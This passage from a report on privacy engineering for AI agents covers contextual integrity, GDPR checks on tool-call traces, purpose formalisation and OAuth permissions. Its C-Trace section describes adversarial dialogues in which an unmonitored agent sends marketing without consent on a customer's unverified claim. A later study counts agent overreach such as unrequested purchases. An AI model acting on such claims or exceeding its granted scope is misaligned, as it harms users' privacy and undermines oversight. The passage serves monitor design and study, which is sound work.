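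The 2006 logic also allowed norms containing "for all" and "there exists", but its enforcement method handled only a simpler logic without those expressions, according to the *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016). Later work closed much of this gap. DeYoung and colleagues formalised all the parts of HIPAA and GLBA that concern transmission, in about 120 pages including the legal text and explanations. They estimated that 12 of 15 GLBA clauses and 47 of 84 HIPAA clauses would need little or no auditing effort for each transmission.

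Many of the remaining clauses depend on facts that no log contains. For example, HIPAA lets a hospital tell the police about a death if it suspects a crime, but no database records that suspicion. Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, therefore mark each statement as true, false or unknown. Their program checks what it can and leaves the rest for a later check or a human auditor. An agent's gate also needs an equivalent of "unknown" so that it doesn't have to record a guess as a fact.

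### The clinic email as a flow

As flows, the email that the assistant sent and a version with only the arrival time differ in one row.

| Parameter | Arrival time only | With the medical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Her assistant, acting for her as an employee | The same |
| Recipient | Her team lead | The same |
| Subject | The user | The same |
| Information type | Working hours | Working hours and a medical treatment |
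| Transmission principle | She asked for a message that she would be late | The same |

Two norms are enough to separate them. The first reflects the office custom, and the second restricts it.

```text
N1  positive   An employee's assistant may tell her team lead
               when she will be absent, and why.

N2  negative   Health information about her may go to her team
               lead only if she agreed to pass it on.
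```

The first email complies because the arrival time satisfies N1 and N2 does not apply to it. The second email mentions her treatment, which N1 permits as a reason for her absence. But N2 also applies to the treatment, and she never agreed to its disclosure, so the email is a breach. The information type makes the difference because it brings in a norm with a stricter transmission principle. If she had written "tell him it's for physio", the second email would have satisfied both norms.

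Neither norm applies to the booking, because the recipient is the clinic, and a patient expects the clinic to know the type of treatment.

The table assumes that someone has already identified the information type, but some of the assistant's data is hard to classify. For example, `location.get_current` returns a pair of coordinates. Nissenbaum argues that raw data such as GPS coordinates and mouse clicks has no social meaning by itself, so privacy norms do not apply to it at all. Yet coordinates may match a clinic's address. The 2006 model has rules for attributes that a party can infer from others, so a developer could record that this address implies a treatment, but such rules cover only inferences that someone has foreseen. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) concedes that contextual integrity seems, at first glance, as vulnerable to inference as the approaches it was meant to improve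 on.

### Where the norms come from

N1 and N2 are made up. The developer of a real system needs a source for such norms, and the usual candidates are the law, surveys and the user.

*GoldCoin* (2024), a project that trains language models to apply privacy law, takes its norms from HIPAA, on the grounds that social expectations are subjective and hard to define. It used a language model to sort the clauses and counted 691 norms, in overlapping categories: 269 permit a flow, 40 forbid one and 555 contain a requirement. The law has the advantage of being already written and enforceable, but its scope is limited. HIPAA binds health insurers, billing clearinghouses and healthcare providers that send records electronically. An employee's assistant is none of these, so a checker built on HIPAA would not cover the clinic email.

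Surveys can identify privacy customs that no statute covers. Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms*, built a system that generates questions by combining roles, information types and transmission principles, such as whether a professor may share a student's grade with a teaching assistant in confidence. More than 450 people took part in a survey of 1,400 questions about education, answering yes, no or irrelevant. When enough of them agreed, the system turned the information flow into a rule in Datalog, a simple logic language. A theorem prover can then search the rules for consequences that respondents never approved, such as a series of individually acceptable steps that passes a grade to another student.

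A survey records what people accept, but they may accept something because they have no choice. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) summarises interviews with 19 US high-school students, who were mostly comfortable with school software collecting data about their academic work. The software is often mandatory, so their comfort may partly reflect compliance.

The user is the authority on her own preferences, but these may differ from both the law and the survey. She may have told her team lead about her back months ago, or she may want nobody at work to know that she sees any doctor. Her preferences also do not determine what is appropriate to share about the friend whose hospital visit is in her calendar.

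These sources often conflict, and not only in marginal cases. Taking a stranger's photograph on a train may be legal and still violate their privacy. Doctors must report certain diseases even though some patients would call that a betrayal. The structure of the 2006 formula suggests one way to combine the sources. Legal prohibitions become negative norms that no preference can override, survey results supply the default permissions, and the user can add her own restrictions or give consent where a norm requires it. The developer must still decide what the agent does when the law requires a disclosure that the user has forbidden.

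### Does language-model research use the theory or only its template?

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, argue that most researchers who use contextual integrity to test language models have adopted its five parameters without the underlying theory. They checked nine works on chatbots and agents against Nissenbaum's four theses. Seven of the nine described flows with all five parameters. Only one treated privacy as appropriate information flow; the others measured leaks of sensitive data, data minimisation or legal compliance. None used norms in Nissenbaum's sense; all relied on substitutes such as statutes, general instructions or annotators' opinions. None examined whether its norms were legitimate.

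Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also object to how these works use the word "context". Several define it as the task at hand, such as planning a trip, whereas Nissenbaum means a whole social sphere with its own purposes. Defining context as the task can lead to a wrong disclosure in the clinic email. An assistant told to share whatever helps with the task could reasonably include the physiotherapy, because a reason makes a message about lateness more convincing. The restriction in N2 comes from the relationship between employees and managers, not from the task.

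Another complaint is that none of the nine works controlled for the wording of the question or the order of the possible answers, though changing either can change a model's judgment of a flow. A model might therefore call the email inappropriate partly because that option came first.

The best reply comes from Nissenbaum's own work. She writes that the series of theses "allows for stops along the way", so a person may accept the first two and reject the rest. The logic she co-wrote in 2006 formalised only the descriptive part of the theory, as Datta acknowledges, and its examples came from legislation. Shvartzshnaider and Nissenbaum themselves derived rules from crowd answers in 2016, though they expected to keep revising them. In practice, a gate has to decide about an email in a fraction of a second and cannot consult ethicists and employee representatives each time. People therefore have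 to make any judgement about legitimacy earlier, when they write or revise the norms.

This reply justifies the engineering, but it gives less support to the conclusions that some researchers draw. Passing a test based on HIPAA shows that a model can apply HIPAA, but doesn't establish whether it respects privacy. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu allow for this distinction, saying that the existing work is not obsolete and that parts of the framework are useful for checking compliance or measuring preferences, provided that researchers describe the result accurately. The problem also occurs outside AI research. *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* (Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak, 2024) found that studies of human-computer interaction also tend to identify appropriate flows with surveys and rarely use the full framework to evaluate them.

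Work from 2026 suggests that privacy research still often ignores context. In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 papers on protecting what people type into chatbots. Over three-quarters proposed a method for every kind of use, and more than half did not discuss its limitations. All 11 publicly available tools they examined were also for general use. They recommend building and testing protections for particular applications. Their evidence concerns prompts, but a single privacy setting seems likely to cause more problems for an agent that moves between a clinic and an office in four tool calls than for a chatbot.

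Other researchers have begun to question the theory itself. At the June 2026 symposium that Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report on, participants said that agents make it unclear who the sender is and whose interests a flow serves. The clinic table lists the assistant as acting for its user, but the company that runs it may have its own interests. Sophia Wushanley challenged the first thesis, suggesting that privacy often does limit sharing and that defenders of privacy could accept this. Noah Apthorpe described "context gaming", in which a company shapes people's expectations until a doubtful flow looks normal. If every booking app asked for a home address, patients would come to expect it, and a check based on expectations would let the assistant fill in the clinic's optional address field. Apthorpe's remedy is to use data minimisation alongside contextual integrity. The clinic's schema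 shows that it can book the appointment without the address, regardless of what patients expect.

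## Turning consent, purpose and data minimisation into checks on a trace

In Europe, the clinic's optional address field is a legal matter as well as an ethical one, because the GDPR requires data minimisation and also has rules on consent, purpose and erasure. Engineers have tried for over twenty years to turn such duties into software. Some parts are easy to check on a trace, but purpose is hard to check because programs usually represent it only as a name.

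### What the GDPR requires

Five articles of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) matter most here. They mainly bind the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's personal data. Processing includes reading, storing and sending the data.

- **Article 4(11)** defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action.
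- **Article 7** requires the controller to be able to demonstrate that the person consented. People may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.
- **Article 5** contains two of the principles. Purpose limitation means collecting data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and not processing it further in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation means using only data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for those purposes.
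- **Article 17** lets people have their data erased in certain cases, for example when the controller no longer needs it. There are exceptions, such as data that the controller has a legal duty to keep.
- **Article 25** requires controllers to build these principles into their systems and, by default, to process only the data that each purpose needs.

Consent is one of six legal grounds for processing data. A shop, for example, may use a buyer's address to deliver a parcel because the contract requires it. A gate that required consent before every tool call would therefore block many lawful calls.

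### Privacy by design, from principles to proofs

Article 25 gave legal force to privacy by design, an older idea that Ann Cavoukian was the first to present widely, according to *Privacy by design in big data* (2015). *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (Addae, Rogachova and colleagues, 2026) summarises its seven principles, which include anticipating risks and making privacy the default setting. These aims are reasonable, but a programmer can't tell from "respect for user privacy" what to build.

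Hoepman (2012) tried to fill this gap in *Privacy Design Strategies*. He observed that developers could already choose from many privacy technologies when they wrote the code, but were "basically empty handed" at the start of a project. He derived eight strategies from data protection law, each general enough to guide a system's first sketch. A strategy leads to design patterns, which are reusable solutions such as pseudonyms that developers then implement with specific technologies. The last column below applies his strategies to the clinic example.

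| Strategy | What it asks for | In the clinic example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise | Process as little personal data as possible | Leave the clinic's optional fields empty |
| Hide | Keep personal data out of plain view | Encrypt the stored trace |
| Separate | Process data in separate compartments | Write the email without access to the booking details |
| Aggregate | Use the least detail that is still useful | Search for a clinic by district instead of coordinates |
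| Inform | Tell people what happens to their data | Show the user the email before sending it |
| Control | Give people a say in it | Let her edit or cancel the email |
| Enforce | Have a privacy policy and enforce it | Put a gate in front of `email.send` |
| Demonstrate | Be able to prove compliance | Record consent events in the trace |

Hoepman checked the strategies against the legal principles and found that design could achieve purpose limitation only in part. The rest depends on procedures and how the organisation works. He also pointed out that no design can make illegitimate processing legitimate.

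Following a strategy such as "minimise" does not prove that the finished design reveals no more than it should. In *Privacy by Design*, Antignac and Le Métayer (2014) argued that designers should settle this in the architecture, meaning the system's main components and what passes between them, because architectural decisions are the hardest to change later. They wanted architectures to be described formally so that a program could check claims about them.

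Their example in *Privacy Architectures* (2014) is a smart electricity meter. The provider has to bill a household without learning when its members cook or sleep. The fee is a sum over time periods:

$$\mathit{Fee}=\sum_t F(S(\mathit{Cons}_t))$$

Here $\mathit{Cons}_t$ is the consumption in period *t*, $S$ is the metering step and $F$ sets the price. The design must meet three requirements:

1. The provider can obtain the fee, written $\mathit{Has}^{all}_P(\mathit{Fee})$.
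2. The provider can obtain none of the individual readings, written $\mathit{Has}^{none}_P(\mathit{Cons})$.
3. The provider knows that the fee is correct.

In the proposed design, a tamper-resistant meter computes the fee and sends it to the provider with a signed statement that the calculation is correct. Under the logic, a component has whatever it measures, receives or computes, plus anything it can derive from these. The second requirement holds because the provider receives only the fee and cannot derive the parts of a sum from the total. The third holds because the provider trusts the meter and verifies the statement.

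The rules must specify what each component can derive. In standard logics of knowledge, everyone knows every logical consequence of what they know. Anyone holding a scrambled version of a value would therefore know the value, and any system that relied on scrambling would fail the check.

An agent's developer can use the method without the logic. If the location tool ran on the user's phone and returned only the name of the nearest clinic, the model would never have her coordinates and could not leak them. Similarly, a `notify_late` tool that accepted only an arrival time could not pass on a medical reason. Restricting the tools in this way protects her better than a gate that inspects free text, because the gate can misclassify the text. The drawback is that someone must foresee the task, and people use agents largely for tasks that nobody built a tool for.

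Antignac and Le Métayer state similar limits for their method. It needs a service that a formula can describe, which rules out a social network that only displays data. It treats a value as either known or unknown, so it would not capture how the name of the nearest clinic narrows down a person's location. It also leaves out purpose limitation and deletion.

### Attaching the policy to the data

Database researchers had already taken another approach to purpose. In 2002, *Hippocratic Databases*, by Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, proposed that databases take responsibility for the privacy of the data they store, as the Hippocratic oath asks of doctors. As eWeek's *IBM at Work on Hippocratic Database* describes the idea, each piece of data would carry a policy giving its purpose of collection, permitted recipients, retention period and authorised users. A program asking for a patient's address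 would have to declare a purpose. The database could then release the address to the billing office for an insurance claim and refuse it to someone raising money for charity.

This protection ends when the data leaves the database. Sticky policies extend it by attaching conditions of use that travel with the data to other organisations, as Lahjouji and Colaco explain. Hoepman suggested that sticky policies could also support erasure, since an attached policy can specify when every holder of a copy should delete it.

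Both ideas moved purpose and consent from a document that nobody consults into records that software reads when the data is used. An agent weakens the link between data and its policy because it rewrites what it reads. A calendar entry may arrive with a policy attached, but the sentence the model writes about it has none unless other software tracks where the content came from.

A more basic problem is that the program requesting the data also declares the purpose. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) notes that such systems usually treat purposes as "atomic identifiers". The software can check whether the word "treatment" in a request matches the one in a policy, but it cannot check whether anyone is being treated.

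### Four predicates over a trace

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) applies these ideas to agents that call tools. Its system, C-Trace, checks compliance with four GDPR principles while the agent runs. C-Trace records six kinds of event: user messages, assistant messages, tool calls, tool results, consents and erasures. It labels each event with the data categories it carries and the purposes it serves.

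The developer supplies a policy for each agent. The main example is a shop assistant adapted from a sample agent that OpenAI published. Its policy declares three purposes (support, sales and marketing), lists the data each needs, and binds every tool to a purpose. For instance, `lookup_customer`, `refund_item` and `notify_customer` are bound to support, and `send_marketing_email` is bound to marketing.

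Each principle becomes a predicate, a condition that is true or false of the trace. Below, $e_i$ is the event at position *i*, $\mathcal{C}(e_i)$ is its set of data categories and $\Pi(e_i)$ is its set of purposes.

**Consent.** If an event processes personal data for a purpose, an earlier event must record consent to that purpose.

$$\forall i,\;c\in\mathcal{C}(e_i),\;\pi\in\Pi(e_i):\;\mathrm{processes}(e_i,c)\wedge\pi\notin\mathrm{LegInt}\;\rightarrow\;\exists j<i:\;e_j=\mathrm{Consent}(\cdot,\pi,\top)$$

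$\mathrm{LegInt}$ contains the purposes, such as support, that need no consent because they rest on the controller's legitimate interests. $\exists$ means "there exists", $\top$ means the person agreed, and the dot stands for any value.

**Purpose limitation.** Every purpose of every event must be in the declared set $D$.

$$\forall i,\;\pi\in\Pi(e_i):\;\pi\in D$$

**Data minimisation.** A tool call may carry only data that at least one of its purposes needs.

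$$\forall i:\;e_i=\mathrm{ToolCall}(\cdot)\;\rightarrow\;\mathcal{C}(e_i)\subseteq\bigcup_{\pi\in\Pi(e_i)}\mathrm{necessary}(\pi)$$

**Erasure.** After a person *s* has asked for erasure, no later event may disclose that person's identifier.

$$\forall i,j:\;e_i=\mathrm{Erasure}(\cdot,s)\wedge j>i\;\rightarrow\;\neg\,\mathrm{discloses}(e_j,s)$$

All four refer only to the current event and earlier ones, so a gate can evaluate them before a call takes effect. C-Trace then forwards the call, blocks it, or removes the offending data and checks it again. It keeps one trace of the events it accepted and another of every event it received, with the verdicts, for an auditor.

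In the main example, a customer has asked about an order and received a refund. In the eighth event, the customer claims to have agreed to marketing the day before and asks to be signed up. Without monitoring, the agent acts on this claim and calls `send_marketing_email`. When C-Trace is monitoring the agent, it searches the first eight events for consent to marketing, finds none and blocks the call.

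The customer's message does not count as consent because C-Trace accepts a consent event only from the application's own mechanism, such as an opt-in form or a register of consents. Article 7 of the EU's GDPR puts the burden of proof on the controller, and a chat message is weak proof because the customer may be mistaken or someone else may have typed it. If the claim is true, the register should contain the earlier consent, and the application can copy it into the trace. A customer whose consent was not recorded has to opt in again, which seems a minor inconvenience.

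C-Trace treats erasure differently and accepts a clear request in a message as an erasure event. This difference makes sense for privacy, because a consent event recorded by mistake permits a disclosure, while a mistaken erasure event prevents one. A mistaken erasure event may also delete records that the customer wanted, however.

C-Trace's consent rule suits a shop better than a personal assistant. Under the rule, neither a customer's claim to have agreed yesterday nor a user's message "tell him it's for physio" creates a consent event. But the customer is reporting earlier consent, while the user is giving consent by typing the message. A personal assistant would need another way to record that consent, such as a confirmation button that shows the text of the email.

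### Results, and what mislabelled data does to them

Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on four agents: the shop assistant, an airline's customer service agent, a medical records assistant and a bank's onboarding assistant. All four ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They were set up to carry out requests without refusing, so the test measured the monitor alone.

Each agent went through 400 dialogues designed to make it violate one of the four principles. Half were reworded versions of a few basic requests, and half opened with text from published collections of adversarial prompts. Each agent also handled 100 legitimate dialogues, including some in which users volunteered sensitive details. A separate program checked each resulting trace against the policy, without using the predicates, to determine whether a violation had got through.

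Without a monitor, the shop assistant sent marketing without consent in every dialogue designed to make it do so. Presidio, Microsoft's tool for recognising personal data in text, let 98% of these violations through. It did much better on excessive data collection, cutting the shop assistant's rate from 80% to 24% in one set of dialogues and from 100% to 6% in the other. One would expect this of a filter that checks one message at a time, because it can recognise a passport number, but an email address doesn't show whether its owner has agreed to marketing.

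C-Trace let no violations through and blocked no legitimate dialogues, provided that every data category was labelled correctly. This result shows only that the code implements the formulas correctly. The program that judged success applied much the same conditions to the same trace, so a correct implementation had to score zero on both measures. The researchers confirmed that the code matched the formulas by writing the policy in two other languages and comparing the verdicts, which agreed on all 400 traces in one comparison and all 720 in the other.

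Kahani and colleagues also asked a language model to judge 251 of the violations from the text of the GDPR, without seeing the predicates. It agreed with the predicates in every erasure case and 99% of minimisation cases, but in only 71% of consent cases. They attribute the gap to real ambiguity about when reusing a support channel requires consent. A checker can therefore score perfectly against a predicate even when there is considerable doubt about whether that predicate captures the law.

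The most useful experiment introduced labelling errors. In one version, the monitor missed each data category with a fixed probability, and in another it detected categories that were not present. The table gives the worst result among the four agents.

| Error rate | Missed: consent | Missed: purpose | Missed: minimisation | Missed: erasure | Legitimate dialogues flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
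| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 16% |
| 25% | 28% | 0% | 24% | 33% | 24% |
| 50% | 53% | 0% | 45% | 60% | 54% |

With 10% of labels missing, up to 12% of real violations went undetected. The purpose column stays at zero only because the experiment left the purpose labels intact, so it doesn't show how well C-Trace works when those labels are wrong.

A missing data label can affect the consent check even though the marketing tool has a fixed purpose. The formula applies the consent predicate to each data category in an event, so if the labeller overlooks the email address in a marketing call, there is nothing left to check and the call passes. A developer could close this gap by treating every call to a marketing tool as processing personal data, whatever the labeller finds. Kahani and colleagues recommend a broader rule of blocking calls when the category is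 unclear.

Real labelling errors are probably worse than random ones. A labeller that doesn't recognise "physio" as health information will miss it every time, so an agent that has learned to write "physio" will always get through. The researchers acknowledge that their noise does not reproduce all the ways a real classifier fails. The predicates added about two microseconds per event, so speed is not an obstacle.

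### What it means to act for a purpose

C-Trace labels an event's purpose mainly from a table that maps tools to purposes, and adds any purpose named in the user's request. Under the definition that Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012) give in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, such a label is true if the person chose the action as part of a plan to achieve that purpose.

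They imagine a doctor who takes an X-ray at a hospital and forwards the patient's record to a private practice, which the doctor owns, for further analysis. Hospital rules allow the transfer only for treatment, and an auditor suspects that the motive was profit.

For the transfer to count as being for treatment, Tschantz and colleagues require it to be non-redundant, meaning that removing it and leaving the rest of the sequence unchanged would leave the purpose less well served. This condition is weaker than requiring the transfer to be necessary. If an MRI scan would have served equally well, neither option was necessary, yet whichever the doctor chose was for the diagnosis. Requiring the transfer to have led to a diagnosis would also be too strict, because a test can fail and still have been for treatment.

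They make this exact with a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning under uncertainty. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each action in each state. The reward $r_p(s,a)$ measures how far action *a* in state *s* serves the purpose *p*. The planner tries to maximise the expected total

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{i}\,r_p(s_i,a_i)\right],\qquad 0<\gamma<1$$

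where $\gamma$ makes later rewards worth less than earlier ones. An action can be for purpose *p* only if it belongs to a plan that maximises this total and contains no redundant steps.

In the doctor's case, a diagnosis is worth 12. The X-ray is clear enough to diagnose from with probability 0.9. Otherwise the doctor has to send the record away, and the practice reaches a diagnosis with probability 0.8. The audit goes as follows:

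1. If the X-ray was clear, an immediate diagnosis is worth $12\gamma$. Sending the record first delays the diagnosis by a step and reduces its value to $12\gamma^2$. No optimal plan for treatment includes the transfer, so the doctor broke the rule.
2. If the X-ray was unclear, the best plan for treatment includes the transfer. The auditor finds no violation, but the doctor may still have acted for profit.

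An audit can therefore prove that an action was not for treatment, but it cannot prove that it was. Under a rule that forbids a purpose, such as "not for profit", the auditor can sometimes show that the doctor complied, by showing that no plan for profit would have included the action, but cannot prove a violation from the behaviour alone.

The definition also matches ordinary usage fairly well. Tschantz and colleagues gave 187 people short scenarios about a hospital that may share records only for treatment. When a case worker planned to treat the patient and the treatment failed, 95% said the case worker had obeyed the rule. When the plan was to cut costs and the patient happened to benefit, 71% said the case worker had broken it. The scenarios stated the plans, which may have led people towards these answers.

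### Where a tool's label and its purpose come apart

Binding tools to purposes is far simpler than modelling plans, and the two methods often give the same result. They differ when the same tool can serve different purposes. Suppose the shop assistant refunds an order, confirms this through `notify_customer`, and then calls `notify_customer` again to advertise a new jacket. The policy binds that tool to support, which needs no consent, and the call carries only the customer's email address, which support is allowed to use. The customer's request mentioned only the refund, so nothing in it would make C-Trace add marketing as a purpose, and all four predicates hold.

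On the planning account, the second message is not for support because it is redundant. Without it, the refund is just as complete and the customer knows just as much about it. The accounts can also differ in the other direction. Suppose a customer asks to hear when a jacket is back in stock, and only `send_marketing_email` can send that notice. The tool's label makes the message marketing, but a plan to answer the customer's request would include it.

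Tschantz and colleagues found the same weakness in older systems that attached purposes to job roles or sections of code. Those systems either always allowed an action or always forbade it.

The method in Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, needs too much modelling and computation for a gate. Someone has to model the environment and put numbers on how well each action serves each purpose. A model with 16,250 states took between four and 70 minutes per audit on a laptop of the time. The method also resolves mixed motives only in some cases. A refund notice that ends with a discount code, for example, serves both support and marketing. Its definition of purpose concerns actions, but an agent may also use information without sending it anywhere, for example by reading order histories to decide whom to contact. *Purpose Restrictions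 on Information Use* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2013) extends the account to cover such use by modelling what the planner knows.

The planning account is probably most useful in practice for writing the policy. Tschantz and colleagues ran simulated cases through their program to work out when a doctor might read the record of someone who was not yet a patient, and turned the answers into a plain operating rule. A shop could do this informally and decide that one `notify_customer` call per completed request counts as support. *Enforcing Purpose of Use via Workflows*, by Jafari, Safavi-Naini and Sheppard, ties purposes to sequences of actions. A sequence such as "look up, refund, notify" would allow one message and reject the advertisement. Someone still has to decide which sequences belong to which purpose, but that is easier than working out what an agent was planning.

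### What the predicates leave out

The consent predicate checks whether the trace contains an earlier consent event for the purpose. As written, it has a dot in place of the person, so it accepts anyone's consent. The user's own consent would cover a friend whose hospital visit is in the user's calendar. The predicate also does not account for withdrawal. Once a consent to marketing is in the trace, it satisfies the predicate for the rest of the session, even if the customer withdraws it a minute later. Both faults are easy to correct by matching the person and requiring that no withdrawal came between the consent and the call.

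The adjectives in Article 4(11) are harder to check. A ticked box looks the same whether the person ticked it freely or because an employer insisted. It is also hard to check whether consent was "informed". In *Exploring Consequences of Privacy Policies with Narrative Generation via Answer Set Programming*, Dabral, Tosch and Martens (2022) point out that clauses in a privacy policy can combine in ways that are not apparent to the people who accept it. Their program generates short sequences of events that a policy permits, such as one in which a patient signs an authorisation and the hospital then sells her records to an advertiser. Showing people such sequences before they agree might make their consent better informed, but a gate would still have no field showing whether it was.

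One option is to record a human judgement and have the software apply it. *PriCL* (Backes, Bendun and colleagues, 2015) does this for case law. It represents a court's decision as a tree of arguments, some of which end in assessments, where a judge has found something to be true given certain facts. The framework stores each assessment with those facts and can apply it to later cases, but it doesn't try to derive the assessment itself, which the researchers consider beyond formal logic. A company's lawyer could similarly record that consent through a certain form is freely given as long as the person can refuse without detriment. The gate would then check which form the person used and whether that condition held.

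The other predicates also cover less than the law does, and occasionally more:

| Principle | What the predicate tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | Whether the policy declares the purpose | Whether the purpose is legitimate and specific, and whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one |
| Data minimisation | Whether a tool call's data is on the list for its purpose | Whether this particular task needs the data, and what tool results bring back |
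| Erasure | Whether a later event discloses the person's identifier | Whether anyone deleted the data |

A developer can satisfy the purpose predicate by adding "analytics" to the list of declared purposes, even if customers were not told about it when they handed over their data. But the predicate is stricter than Article 5 in one respect, because Article 5 allows new purposes that are compatible with the original one.

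### The clinic calls under the same predicates

A policy for the clinic example needs two purposes.

```text
PURPOSE          DATA IT NEEDS
booking          name, phone number, time slot, health
absence_notice   arrival time

TOOL                       PURPOSE
calendar.list_events       booking
location.get_current       booking
clinic.book_appointment    booking
email.send                 absence_notice
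```

Suppose the user pressed a button to confirm the task, and the application recorded her consent to both purposes. That record is enough to satisfy the consent predicate, although how much her consent covers is a separate question. The purpose predicate also holds, and nobody has asked for erasure, so only data minimisation remains to be checked.

| Tool call | Personal data in the arguments | Verdict |
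|---|---|---|
| `calendar.list_events` | None | Passes |
| `location.get_current` | None | Passes |
| `clinic.book_appointment` | Name, phone number, time slot, health, home address | Home address is not on the list |
| `email.send` | Arrival time, health | Health is not on the list |

The predicate catches the address and the medical reason. It misses the two calls that collected too much, because it checks only what a tool call sends, and the 14 calendar entries and the coordinates came back as results. It also misses the note about recurring back pain. The clinic needs the type of treatment, which is health data, so the list has to include "health", and the predicate then allows anything in that category.

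The consent predicate would have allowed the email, since she had agreed to an absence notice and the formula doesn't check what the notice contains. The verdict depends entirely on the entry "arrival time" in the list of necessary data. Whoever wrote that entry made the same choice as whoever wrote the exception for unrequested health details in the counts-as rules, but made it in a configuration file.

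### Necessary and still inappropriate

Now suppose that her employer replaces emails with an absence form that goes to the team lead and requires a reason. The assistant cannot report the absence without giving one, so the policy's author adds "health" to the data that an absence notice needs. The minimisation predicate then holds for a message saying that she has physiotherapy.

The message still breaks the norm that health information may go to her team lead only if she agreed to pass it on. She consented to an absence notice, but an employee who must complete the form to avoid trouble has hardly given that consent freely. The data is necessary only because somebody designed the form to require it. Necessity is relative to a purpose, and the purpose can be bad. For example, a company that sells lists of people with back pain needs to know who has it.

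None of the four predicates checks who receives the information, which is one of the five parameters of contextual integrity. They test the information type and one transmission principle, consent, and the erasure predicate also identifies the subject. Leaving out the recipient does little harm in the shop, because each tool has an obvious recipient and marketing emails go to the customer. It matters more for the assistant, which can use `email.send` to write to anyone.

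The fix is to make the list of permitted data depend on the recipient's role *r* as well as the purpose, replacing $\mathrm{necessary}(\pi)$ with $\mathrm{permitted}(\pi,r)$. Health data could then go to the clinic for a booking and to the company's occupational health service for an absence, but not to the team lead. To apply this rule, the gate must be able to identify `team.lead@example.com` as her team lead's address, and the tool call doesn't contain that information.

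## Deciding what a user's permission covers

A consent event in a trace records that the user agreed to something, but it doesn't establish how much the agreement covers. The woman in the clinic example asked her assistant to send one message to one person. It can do so only because she connected her email account earlier, and that connection lets it send any message to anyone.

### What an OAuth grant authorises

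Assistants usually get access to accounts through OAuth, a standard that lets one application act in a user's account at another without learning the password. When she connects her email, the following happens:

1. The assistant sends her browser to the email provider with a list of the scopes it wants. A scope is a named permission, such as "send mail".
2. She logs in, and the provider shows her the list.
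3. She clicks "Allow", and the provider gives the assistant an access token, a digital pass that carries those scopes.
4. The assistant attaches the token to every later request.
5. The email service checks that the token is valid and covers "send mail". It then sends whatever the assistant wrote.

The email service has no record of what she later asked the assistant to do, so it cannot compare the request with the permission.

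| | What the scope allows | What she asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Anyone | Her team lead |
| Number of messages | Any number | One |
| Content | Anything | That she will be late on Thursday |
| Duration | Until the access expires or she disconnects the account | Until the message has gone |

The mismatch arises because a scope names an operation without its details. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a scope that lets an agent call `TRANSFER` but cannot limit it to transferring $100 to Bob. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can carry such details, but each call then needs its own scope, which in effect means asking the user every time. Some details also don't exist yet when she grants access, such as the arrival time in the email, which depends on the slot the clinic offers. Ibrahim and Li (2026) add in *Overlaying Governance* that a token's contents stay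 fixed once the provider issues it, so a later instruction such as "don't mention the physio" would not change it.

Consumer agents now need wide access to do their work. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse can compare flight prices and book a flight without supervision. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tasks require privileged access to sensitive data. Some agents bypass scopes altogether. *Agentic artificial intelligence*, February 2026 guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), describes tools that let an agent view the user's screen and control the cursor. Such an agent can reach the same data and take the same actions as the user.

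### Four ways to get permission

| Design | When the user decides | In the clinic example |
|---|---|---|
| Broad consent at connection | Once, on the OAuth screen | Any email may go out |
| Approval of each action | Before every call | She sees the email and can stop it |
| Permissions derived from the task | When she states the task | One message to her team lead about being late may go out |
| Standing preferences | In advance, for a kind of action | A rule such as "never send health information to work" stops the email |

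Broad consent is easiest for the user, but it is weak evidence of what she wants. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reviews earlier research that found few people notice or understand the permission screens that appear when they install an app.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. Its chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* warns that organisations may set purposes broadly enough to cover anything an agent might do, and says they should not give agents access to information just because it might be useful later. Some of the people the ICO consulted favoured more open access, because context helps an agent perform better. The report presents the ICO's early thinking and is not formal guidance, as Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*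 points out.

### What people approve when an agent asks

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three ways of making permission decisions. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

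Some participants approved or denied each action individually. Others saw only the actions that a language model had flagged after comparing each one with the task. The rest chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approval of every action | Model review first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
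| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Requiring approval for every action blocked the most overreach, but people still let 40% of it through. The model flagged all seven cases of overreach and only three actions that the tasks required, but the people who saw its prompts approved 46% of the overreach.

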